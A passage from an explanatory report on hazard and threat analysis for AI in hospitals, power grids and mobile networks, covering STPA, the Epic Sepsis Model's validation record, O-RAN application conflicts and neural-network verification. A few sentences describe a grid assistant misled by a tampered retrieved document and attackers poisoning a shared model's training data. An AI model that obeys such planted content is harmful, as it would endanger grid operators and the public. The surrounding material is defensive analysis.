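None of the hazards refers to the software. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because a team that already suspects one component tends to overlook other causes. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the design, such as "a patient with sepsis must receive treatment within the agreed time".

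The team then draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller relies on. The patient's condition is at the bottom, as the process everyone is trying to control.

| Controller | Control actions | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alerts the nurse | Vital signs, test results and orders in the record |
| Nurse | Examines the patient, calls the physician, gives drugs | The alert, the record, the patient's appearance |
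| Physician | Orders tests, starts and stops antibiotics | The nurse's call, test results, an examination |

The model can be treated as a controller even though a nurse can ignore it, because Leveson and Thomas don't require a controller to be obeyed. They note that a team that lists an alert as "feedback" instead will usually find the same problems one step later. The information column deserves as much care as the actions, because every controller acts on a picture of the process that may be wrong. A nurse who sees no alert may conclude that the patient is at low risk when the software hasn't calculated a score.

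**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the situation requires it; it causes harm when provided; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The last applies only to actions that continue over time. The team must also state the circumstances, because they determine whether an action such as an alert is safe.

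**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks what could cause each unsafe action and writes a requirement to prevent it. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The model raises no alert for a patient with untreated sepsis [H1] | The blood count isn't back, so the software withholds its score, and the nurse reads the blank as low risk | Display "no score yet"; nurses screen the patient by hand until a score appears |
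| Provided | The model alerts for a patient without sepsis while another patient needs the nurse [H3] | The hospital copied its threshold from one with different patients | Set the threshold from the hospital's own records, with a limit on alerts per nurse per shift |
| Too late | The model alerts when treatment can no longer prevent organ damage [H1] | The score depends heavily on antibiotic orders, so it stays low until someone already suspects an infection | Measure how far alerts come ahead of the clinicians' first suspicion, and reject a model that only follows them |
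| Stopped too soon | The software silences alerts for eight hours after the first, and the patient gets worse in the meantime [H1] | The nurse examined the patient early, found little and closed the alert | End the silence whenever a vital sign or test result passes a set limit |

A correct and timely alert can also achieve nothing if the nurse has learned that most alerts are false. STPA treats this as a separate case, in which a safe action is not carried out. The team might require a short bedside check that any nurse can do, and measure how long nurses take to respond. It then asks the same four questions about the nurse's call and the physician's orders. For example, a physician who continues antibiotics for days after tests have ruled out an infection has let an action go on too long [H2]. An intruder who altered test results could also cause several of these unsafe actions, and security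 extensions of STPA add such causes to the analysis.

Each requirement traces back through an unsafe action and a hazard to a loss. If a manager later wants to remove "no score yet" to tidy the screen, the record shows which patients the message protects.

### The record of a real sepsis alert

Three of the scenarios in the table resemble problems found with a real product. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared its scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, between December 2018 and October 2019.

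The model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), missing 1,709 of 2,552. Yet it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 per cent of the total. NEJM Journal Watch pointed out that only 12 per cent of these alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Most of those patients were already getting antibiotics in time. The model identified just 183 whose antibiotics were late, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

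Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's co-authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which doctors don't find meaningful. Epic had verified the model against a requirement that was wrong for the ward, which is a failure of validation.

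The study covered one hospital system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found an area under the curve as low as 0.47, which is worse than guessing, and as high as 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

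Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to detect 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version.

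These figures count each patient once, but a nurse has to deal with every alert. At the same thresholds, the hospitals would have to examine or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

The 2026 evaluation also bears out three rows of the table:

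- Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria within that hour and without a count, so no reliable score could have warned anyone.
- The threshold needed to detect 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.
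- The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues give as a possible reason for its poor performance.

Clinicians were using the alerts during the evaluation, which may have inflated the model's measured performance. An alert can prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders as part of how they identified sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

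A team using STPA in 2018 could have noticed that an alert which depends on antibiotic orders may arrive late, and insisted on testing the model on the hospital's own patients before switching it on. Only that test, not STPA itself, could have shown an area under the curve of 0.63. Local tests are needed for more than sepsis models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in the company's own. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. These hospitals and organisations also need to repeat the test from time to time, since a model's performance can decline.

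### Matching the effort to the consequence

A utility with dozens of AI tools can't analyse all of them this thoroughly, and most of the tools don't need it. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on power system security, sorts them by consequence. Its engineers have long recommended starting from the events an operator could not accept, and designing the plant so that neither an attack nor a fault can easily cause them. The laboratory calls this approach Cyber-Informed Engineering, and *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI in electric utilities.

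The workbook takes a utility through five steps: finding where it needs help, choosing a use of AI, checking whether it is ready, planning the work, and selecting safeguards. A catalogue rates each use as low, moderate, high or highest consequence, according to what would happen if the AI failed, gave wrong answers or slowly got worse. These consequences range from some lost efficiency at the lowest rating to failures that could cascade across the grid at the highest.

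The utility then scores its plan from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories, including loss of service, safety and damage to equipment. A total of up to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium, and 31 or more high. The team also considers what would happen if the system were unavailable, inaccurate or slow, which is close to an FMEA of the AI component. Higher consequences call for stronger safeguards, such as a manual override that works without a restart or a conventional control system kept running as a backup. The online version, Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, separates the risk of a use from the readiness of a particular organisation, since a small utility may be unfit to run something that a large one handles easily.

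Adding up the scores is the method's weakest point. A plan that scored 5 for safety, 5 for loss of service and 0 for everything else would total 10, which counts as low risk. The catalogue's separate rating may catch such a case, but it would be safer to let the worst single score set the risk level.

The catalogue's ratings also depend on how people work. The catalogue rates the prediction of equipment failures as low consequence because engineers review the recommendations before scheduling work, and because ordinary inspections continue. If the utility later cancels those inspections to save money, the rating no longer holds. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise periodically, for example every year. A team can finish the first phase, which includes the scoring, in a single session, so a utility could use it to choose the few systems that warrant a full STPA.

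### How STPA compares with other methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. However, Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and their handbook gives few details of these comparisons except references to presentations at MIT workshops.

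*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a more modest result. Participants applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (which works back from an accident through combinations of failures) to safety-critical software that contained no AI. Those using STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those using FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those using fault trees. But they took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for people doing a short exercise.

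The evidence is thinner for learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version that also examines how developers collect data and train the model. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complicated. The extra hazards are unsurprising, since DeepSTPA covers more of the system's life, but they suggest that a hospital should include the people who choose the training data in its control structure.

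None of this shows that STPA prevents more accidents. A longer list of scenarios may just contain more that will never happen. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a better test, in which researchers compare the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that occurred over a system's lifetime. This test would take decades for systems that last that long. Some teams combine methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA alongside an older technique that applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each function.

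### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

The most common complaint about STPA is that it takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. The paperwork can also grow quickly. If each of the three controllers in the sepsis example had three actions, the four kinds of unsafe action would produce 36 questions. Asking each question for five types of patient would make 180, before the team had written any scenarios.

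Supporters reply that a team can begin with the worst losses and a rough diagram, and add detail only where it finds problems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The effort was worthwhile if that judgement is right, though it is easier to see how to prevent an incident after it has happened.

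Language models may reduce the labour of hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses one to help complete the repetitive parts, while software tracks the links between losses, hazards and requirements. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposes similar help for teams building products that contain machine learning, which often have no safety engineer. A language model can draft 180 questions faster than a committee can, but a long, fluent list looks complete, and reviewers may stop thinking about what is missing from it. Much of the value of the analysis comes from a nurse, a physician and a programmer discovering that they had different ideas of what a blank screen means.

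This dependence on who takes part is an objection to the method, since two teams may reach different results for the same system. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal procedure for writing scenarios makes the results more repeatable and often exposes unknown flaws, although it takes longer to teach. But a formal procedure can't make up for a poor diagram of the control structure. The diagram for the sepsis alert has no row for the committee that sets the threshold, so a team that started from it could easily overlook how that committee learns about missed cases.

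The hardest objection to STPA is that it doesn't supply the rate of dangerous failure that the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 require. Leveson and Thomas answer that software and people don't fail at random, so a calculated rate would be false precision, and that teams can rank their findings by the losses they lead to. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, offers a compromise by adding the risk priority number used in FMEA.

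Severity alone does little to help a hospital rank problems, because nearly everything in the sepsis analysis could lead to a death. Managers also need to know whether a problem occurs every shift or once in ten years, and they can often find this out for an alert that is already running. The evaluations of the Epic model measured how often it missed cases, how many alerts were false and how many patients had no score. A hospital can use STPA to decide which of these rates to measure, then calculate them from its own records.

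Combining the rates is harder. Suppose the alert misses four cases in ten and the nurses, working without it, would miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, we can multiply the two rates, and only one case in 25 gets past both. But their mistakes won't be independent if both rely on the patient's temperature and nobody has taken it.

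## Modelling attacks, accidents and shared dependencies together

Two safeguards are little better than one if the same cause can defeat both, as a missing temperature reading could defeat both the sepsis alert and the nurse. Suppose three warning systems monitor the same stretch of power grid, and each misses one dangerous overload in a thousand. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same overload one time in a billion (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). But if 5 per cent of each system's misses come from a fault in a model that all three use, and that fault makes them fail together, the chance of a joint miss is about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. This makes a joint miss about 50,000 times as likely, although each system on its own is as reliable as before.

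Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and they call the 5 per cent share the beta factor. Adding a fourth system built on the same model would leave the chance at one in 20,000, and so would removing every fault that the systems don't share. The 5 per cent is an illustration. Operators can seldom measure the real share, because vendors often don't say which models or data they use, and three products with different names may rest on one general-purpose model. The calculation also assumes that the fault appears by chance, not because an attacker triggers it.

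A threat model or hazard analysis of one warning system won't reveal the problem, since nothing about that system looks wrong. A team will find the shared model only if it maps all three systems together with their suppliers. Supporters of joint modelling, often called holistic threat modelling, argue that much of the risk in infrastructure lies in connections like these, whether between a model and the staff who rely on it, a company and its suppliers, or one network and its neighbours.

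### One set of losses, two kinds of cause

The best-known method of analysing attacks and accidents together is STPA-Sec. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents it as an extension of the hazard analysis method STPA. A team uses the same losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions as in STPA, but in the last step it looks for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each unsafe action.

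In the sepsis example, one unsafe action was a missing alert, and its accidental cause was a blood count that hadn't come back. A hostile cause would be an intruder who blocks the laboratory's messages. Displaying "no score yet" helps in both cases. It doesn't help if the intruder replaces a high temperature with a normal one, because the software then displays a low score. Detecting that change needs a separate control, such as comparing the record with the thermometer's own log. Listing accidental and hostile causes side by side shows the team which controls cover both.

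Young and Leveson want security teams to focus less on threats and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. An owner can change the system's design but can't choose who attacks it. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security.

A joint analysis can also reveal conflicting requirements. Locking an account after five wrong passwords keeps out an intruder, but it also keeps out a tired engineer during a storm. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method for detecting such conflicts automatically by combining STPA with a NIST guide to risk assessment.

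STPA-Sec's control structure shows commands and feedback, so a team can overlook a document that passes between several people but carries no command. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds the data flows that security engineers usually draw. It also describes STPA-SafeSec, which links each box in the abstract diagram to real equipment and includes security problems that don't affect safety. Other joint methods, such as FMVEA, start from components. FMVEA adds vulnerabilities to the list of failures in an FMEA. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) cites a comparison on self-driving vehicles in which STPA-Sec was stronger on people and organisations, while CHASSIS covered information flows and what a misuser might do more closely.

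### Two healthy applications on one network

Mobile networks are a good test because several companies' software can control the same equipment. A radio access network consists of the masts, radios and computers that connect phones to the rest of the network. Operators have usually bought all of it from one vendor. An open radio access network, or O-RAN, divides this network into parts with standard interfaces so that different vendors can supply them. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30 operators have committed to the approach.

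An O-RAN controller runs small applications that adjust the network, many of which use machine learning. The faster ones, called xApps, act within 10 milliseconds to one second, too fast for a person to approve each command. Slower ones, called rApps, set policies for the xApps to follow.

In a hypothetical town, cell A serves the railway station and cell B the streets next to it. Late one evening, A is nearly full and B nearly empty. An energy-saving application detects that B is lightly loaded and lowers its transmit power. A load-balancing application from another vendor detects that A is crowded and changes the threshold at which phones move from A to B. Each application has worked correctly, but phones at the edge of B now move to B when its signal is too weak for them, and they drop their calls or go back to A. The load balancer detects that A is full again and changes the threshold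 further. Somebody near the station trying to call an ambulance may not get through.

Threat modelling either application would reveal no attacker here. In a hazard analysis, the energy-saving application's vendor would treat the load balancer as part of the surroundings, if the vendor knew about it at all. The joint analysis starts from the loss, which is that someone can't reach the emergency services. This could happen because a phone has no usable signal (H1) or because the cell has no capacity for another call (H2). The control diagram shows two controllers sending commands to cell B, so the team has to ask when each command becomes unsafe in combination with the other.

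| Unsafe control action | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy saver lowers B's power while phones are moving there [H1] | Each application uses load figures from before the other's last change | A tampered application reports that B is empty | Hold back power cuts at any cell that is receiving phones |
| The load balancer moves phones to a cell too weak to serve them [H1] | The vendor tested it only on masts with constant power | An intruder falsifies B's reported signal strength | Check the signal that the phones themselves measure |
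| The load balancer leaves a full cell as it is [H2] | An update changes how it counts phones | Someone floods the controller, and commands arrive late | Reserve room for emergency calls in every cell |
| Both applications misjudge the load at once [H1, H2] | Their vendors built on the same forecasting model | An attacker poisons that model's training data | Find out which models the vendors share; base one check on a separate source |

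The first requirement works whether the data is stale or someone has tampered with the application, as long as the check uses a count of moving phones that the application can't alter. The last row shows the common-mode failure from the warning systems, which neither vendor could find alone.

O-RAN researchers sort such conflicts by how hard they are to detect. In a direct conflict, two applications request incompatible changes to the same setting, which the controller can detect by comparing the requests. The conflict in the town is indirect, because one application changes power and the other a threshold, and they interact only through their effect on phones. To detect it, the controller needs a record of which settings affect which measurements. An implicit conflict arises through an effect missing from that record. *QACM* (2024) gives the example of one application that protects the service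 of certain users and another that tries to minimise how often phones change cells, which can interfere in ways that are particularly hard to find.

*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) presents a method for the controller to detect all three types of conflict. In simulation, the method significantly improved the network's performance but slightly reduced reliability.

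A later experiment is more detailed, though it covers a direct conflict over transmit power rather than the load-balancing case. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices. One application issued commands to raise power when the signal was weak, while another issued commands to lower it to save energy. Each could issue a command every half second. The operator's signal limit was −95 dBm, on a scale where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal.

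Their method predicts how strong the signal would be if both commands went ahead. In earlier runs, 95 per cent of these predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value, so the method allows for an error of that size. If the prediction is −91.64 dBm or better, an error of that size would not take the signal below the limit, and both commands go through. If the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, the signal would be too weak even if it were 3.36 decibels stronger than predicted, so the method limits or blocks the power reduction. For predictions in between, it delays the reduction for at most two cycles while it waits for new measurements. The researchers compared this method with doing nothing and with a fixed rule that always favoured coverage over energy saving.

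| Policy | Signal below the limit when decisions were made | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.8% | 68.4 | 4,513 |
| Fixed priority | 78.5% | 76.8 | 4,426 |
| Wadud and colleagues' method | 58.2% | 80.2 | 4,396 |

Managing the conflict therefore both improved coverage and saved energy. Rates of weak signal are probably high partly because the coverage application acts only when the signal is already poor. Even so, the signal was below the limit at more than half of the decisions under the best policy, and in 30 cases blocking every power cut would not have restored it.

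Wadud and colleagues also report that their method intervened 30 per cent less often than the fixed rule, 280 times compared with 400 in the run they describe. But the method also delayed 101 commands, so it changed or delayed 381 out of 400. They acknowledge that their simple predictor ignores some effects of buildings and of phones changing cells, so its errors may be larger in a dense city.

All of these methods assume that applications and masts report accurate information. The O-RAN Alliance's threat model, available as a European specification in ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), has separate chapters on threats against xApps, rApps and machine-learning systems. But *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) argues that the specifications still lack a way to verify that a running application is intact. Without one, a conflict manager could end up resolving conflicts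 between an intact application and a tampered one. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) covers the evidence an operator should require before letting a third party's application run.

Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the conflict between the two applications. In the town, both vendors could correctly say that their product works. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* warns that networks with several vendors can have security gaps where responsibility is unclear, and proposes a chart of who is responsible, who is accountable and who must be consulted. The same chart could assign responsibility for this conflict, which nobody would otherwise have a contractual duty to fix.

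### How failures might spread further

A common-mode failure affects several systems at once, whereas in a cascade one failure causes the next. For example, a demand forecast that is too low can leave a grid with too little generation in the right places. If a line then overloads, its relay disconnects it and the power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The disruption can then spread to neighbouring grids and the hospitals and phone masts they supply.

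Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed work on general-purpose models and agents in critical infrastructure to find out what is known about AI's part in such events (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, *SoK*, August 2026). They defined five dimensions of risk and split each into ten narrower questions, which they call probes. They then screened 250 records, mostly from 2015 to January 2026, kept 226, and recorded which of the 50 probes each source helped to answer. One source can count towards several dimensions.

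| Dimension | Question | Sources | How research differs from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders do with AI that they couldn't before? | 157 | Researchers test AI in controlled settings; defenders have to wait for human approval |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an attacker get in through data, models or suppliers? | 65 | Researchers often assume they can inspect a model; operators often have a vendor who reveals little |
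| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread between systems? | 23 | Researchers usually test one bounded system; real systems share models and data |
| Control authority | Who or what decides the outcome when a system is compromised? | 40 | Researchers often take human oversight for granted; operators need time and information to use it |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from a failure? | 35 | Researchers often assume skilled staff and mature tools; many operators are still acquiring them |

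Thapa and colleagues illustrate the dimensions with a grid operator's assistant that recommends an unsafe switching step after someone tampers with a document it retrieves. In a list of attacks, this would be classed as prompt injection or poisoning. Their example continues past the operator's decision. Changed protection settings strain neighbouring systems, other tools reuse the false information, and nobody is sure whether the vendor or the operator should investigate.

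The mismatch in the last column matters for testing. Researchers usually score a detector by its accuracy or speed. Thapa and colleagues think operators should measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time it takes someone to read the alert, get approval and act on it. If a detector flags a faulty radio application within a second but approval to stop it takes 40 minutes, an application that makes a decision every half second will make 4,800 more while the operator waits for approval.

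The review is much weaker on cascades, with only 23 of its 226 sources covering how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues say this evidence is comparatively sparse because such cascades are hard to observe and validate. Their account of AI failures spreading across sectors faster than people can respond is therefore plausible but supported by little observation. The 157 sources on capabilities don't show that capabilities are the greater danger, since the counts measure how much has been written about a topic rather than how often incidents occur.

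The researchers concede that fixing the dimensions in advance may also have favoured evidence that fitted them. They included safety failures only where these involved security, so the review might not cover the case of the outdated relay manual. An operator can use the five questions to check a joint model for omissions, but still needs a hazard analysis for accidents of that kind.

### AI tools missing from the diagram

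A joint model covers only the systems its authors know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports another CSIRO study, on "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. The researchers interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists from 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations supplied energy, ten ran water and sewerage services, and seven were in communications.

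Staff at all but one organisation used unapproved public chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations and write code. One participant estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people did so. The organisation that reported no such use said this was because it had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Much of the use began before there were policies or approved tools, and it continued afterwards. Participants reported no unapproved agents, and nobody described a chatbot with any role in controlling equipment.

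Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three routes by which AI escapes an organisation's checks:

- Staff paste material into public tools. Participants mentioned engineering drawings, spreadsheets and code that contained personal information.
- Vendors switch on AI features in software that the organisation has already approved, or change the model behind a feature without notice.
- Administrators and developers install models or build their own document-search assistants, and security staff find out only when the builders want to share them.

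The people involved were mostly trying to save time, so a search for malicious insiders would miss them. But an engineering drawing in an outside company's records could help an attacker, and a wrong answer copied into a maintenance procedure could injure a worker. A security team might deal with the drawing and leave the wrong answer to the safety team, which doesn't know about the tool. Shadow AI can also create shared dependencies that don't appear in any contract. If engineers at three utilities check their procedures with the same public chatbot, one misleading answer could reach all three. The study didn't measure how often this happens.

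Participants described the incidents so far as minor. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that this makes organisations tolerate the practice until something serious happens. Many participants doubted that blocking would work, because people can use their own phones, which the organisation cannot monitor. More common responses were to monitor use, train staff and offer an approved tool. One organisation's monitoring produced more than 1,300 alerts in a month, so monitoring also requires staff time to review alerts.

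The findings rest on what senior people said about their own organisations. They may not know what happens in a substation at night, and some had reason to play down breaches. The study included no hospitals, and 27 organisations in one country can't give a reliable rate for infrastructure in general. Still, near-unanimous reports from three sectors give an operator good reason to assume that its own diagram has gaps and to ask staff, without threatening them, what they use.

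### Can anyone finish such a model?

One objection is that a model of everything can't be completed or checked. Twenty applications on a radio controller form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might conflict. Each application also has suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. By the time a team has drawn all this, some vendor will have changed an AI model. Like a long list of hazards, a huge diagram can also look complete when it isn't.

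Work on O-RAN suggests that upkeep is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Villa and colleagues turned specifications, research papers and records of known flaws into a database with over 350 entries and 1,250 links between them. Extracting the contents of 35 papers took 65 minutes with a language model, compared with about 15 hours by hand. Updating the database for a new version of the specifications takes about seven minutes of guided work, plus the model's processing time.

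Software can check part of such a database too. While preparing it, Villa and colleagues found 11 typographical errors in the specifications. The database later detected these automatically, because it rejects any link to an undefined component. A query also showed that the unit that processes radio signals in real time has dozens of documented threats but little experimental research on its security. These checks of consistency and coverage can't reveal a threat that no source mentions. The database also has no category for losses, hazards or control actions, so it would need another layer to represent the two applications in the town.

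Shared responsibility limits the analysis more than size does. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, points out that independent organisations share responsibility for the whole when their systems work together. A grid operator can't order a neighbouring grid or a cloud company to disclose its models, so the team can only write down an assumption, such as "the neighbour's forecast doesn't use our vendor's model", and ask the other organisation to confirm it.

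Supporters of joint modelling reply that a model doesn't have to cover everything. A team can start from a few unacceptable losses, which excludes most of what could be modelled, and trace a supplier further only if one fault there could defeat two or more safeguards against the same loss. This rule keeps the work manageable, but it will miss implicit conflicts, which by definition run through connections nobody has included in the model. The published evidence for joint methods consists largely of worked cases and simulations, which don't establish that these methods prevent more losses than separate security and safety teams that talk regularly.

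Searching for shared dependencies has the clearest benefit. If the owner of the three warning systems learns that they use the same model and replaces it in one of them, the shared fault can cause only two to fail. The system would then miss an overload only if the third failed independently at the same time, which reduces the chance of a miss from one in 20,000 to about one in 20 million. This holds only if the replacement is independent of the original model, which a different vendor's model would not be if it were trained on the same flawed records.

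## Proving properties of the AI component

The owner of the three warning systems needs a second, independent model because any one model might miss an overload. Another approach is to prove mathematically that a single model can't make a particular mistake.

Testing can't prove that a property holds for every possible input, because there are too many inputs to try. If a model reads 20 measurements from a grid, testing every combination of a low, medium and high value for each would take about 3.5 billion tests and still leave the values in between untested. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes a grid controller that engineers have tested against equipment failures in many kinds of weather, but not against a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as cloud cuts renewable output. He adds that repairing failures one at a time can create new ones. If a controller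 wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, a rule against doing so may later block a necessary emergency shutdown.

Engineers can estimate a failure rate from test results, but a proof covers every input in a stated set, including combinations nobody thought of.

### What a proof claims

To prove something about a neural network, engineers must specify a property, which is a precise statement about the output, and an input set, the inputs for which the property must hold. For example, they might prove that the network never outputs a voltage setting above the limit when the load is between 0 and 200 megawatts. The proof would not cover a load of 201 megawatts. It would also apply only to one fixed set of weights, so engineers would have to repeat it after retraining the network.

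A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can report that the property holds, that the property fails, or that the result is undecided. If it reports a failure, it also gives a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "undecided" is sound.

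### A proof worked by hand

Many neural networks consist of layers that calculate weighted sums and pass each one through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. The following network has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose x is a change in a grid's load, on a scale from −1 to 1, and y is the change in a generator's output that the network orders. The generator can't safely raise its output by more than 1.5, so the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

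The quickest method is to calculate **interval bounds**. As x runs from −1 to 1, x + 1 runs from 0 to 2, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The second's lies between 0 and 1. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but they don't prove that y stays below 1.5. They are too wide because the calculation doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and zero or less in the second.

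The proof succeeds if we split the input set at x = 0 and keep x as a symbol:

- When x is between −1 and 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x + 1. So y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- When x is between 0 and 1, both units pass on their inputs. So y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because in the second half plain intervals give 1 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second, so y could still seem to reach 2. Intervals would work if we also split that half at 0.5. One more split adds little computation here, but splitting the range of each of 20 inputs in half produces more than a million pieces.

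**Linear relaxation** keeps the symbols without splitting by enclosing the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line x. The first unit never receives a negative number, so it outputs x + 1. Subtracting the lower line gives y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1, and subtracting the upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. Zero is also a valid lower line, but it would give only y ≤ 2, so leading verifiers search for the lines that produce the tightest bounds. Even the best lines are usually inexact in larger networks, and the error builds up from layer to layer.

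A **mixed-integer encoding** turns the network into an optimisation problem. Each ReLU gets a switch r, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. If the unit receives x and outputs z, the constraints are:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ ur, z ≤ x − l(1 − r)

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on the unit's input, which are −1 and 1 for the second unit. With r = 0 the constraints force z to be 0, and with r = 1 they force z to equal x. A solver then searches for the largest value of x + 1 − z and finds 1. The encoding is exact, but every ReLU that might be on or off needs a switch. A network with 150 switches has up to 2¹⁵⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10⁴⁵.

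**Branch and bound** avoids checking most of these patterns. The verifier first calculates quick bounds for the whole input set. If these don't show whether the property holds, it splits the set, or considers one ReLU as on and then as off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards every part in which the property holds and splits the rest further, until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. Tighter bounds let it discard parts sooner, so fast verifiers combine branch and bound with linear relaxation.

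### How well the tools work

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. Each problem has a network, a property, an input set and a time limit. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters and the largest has 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

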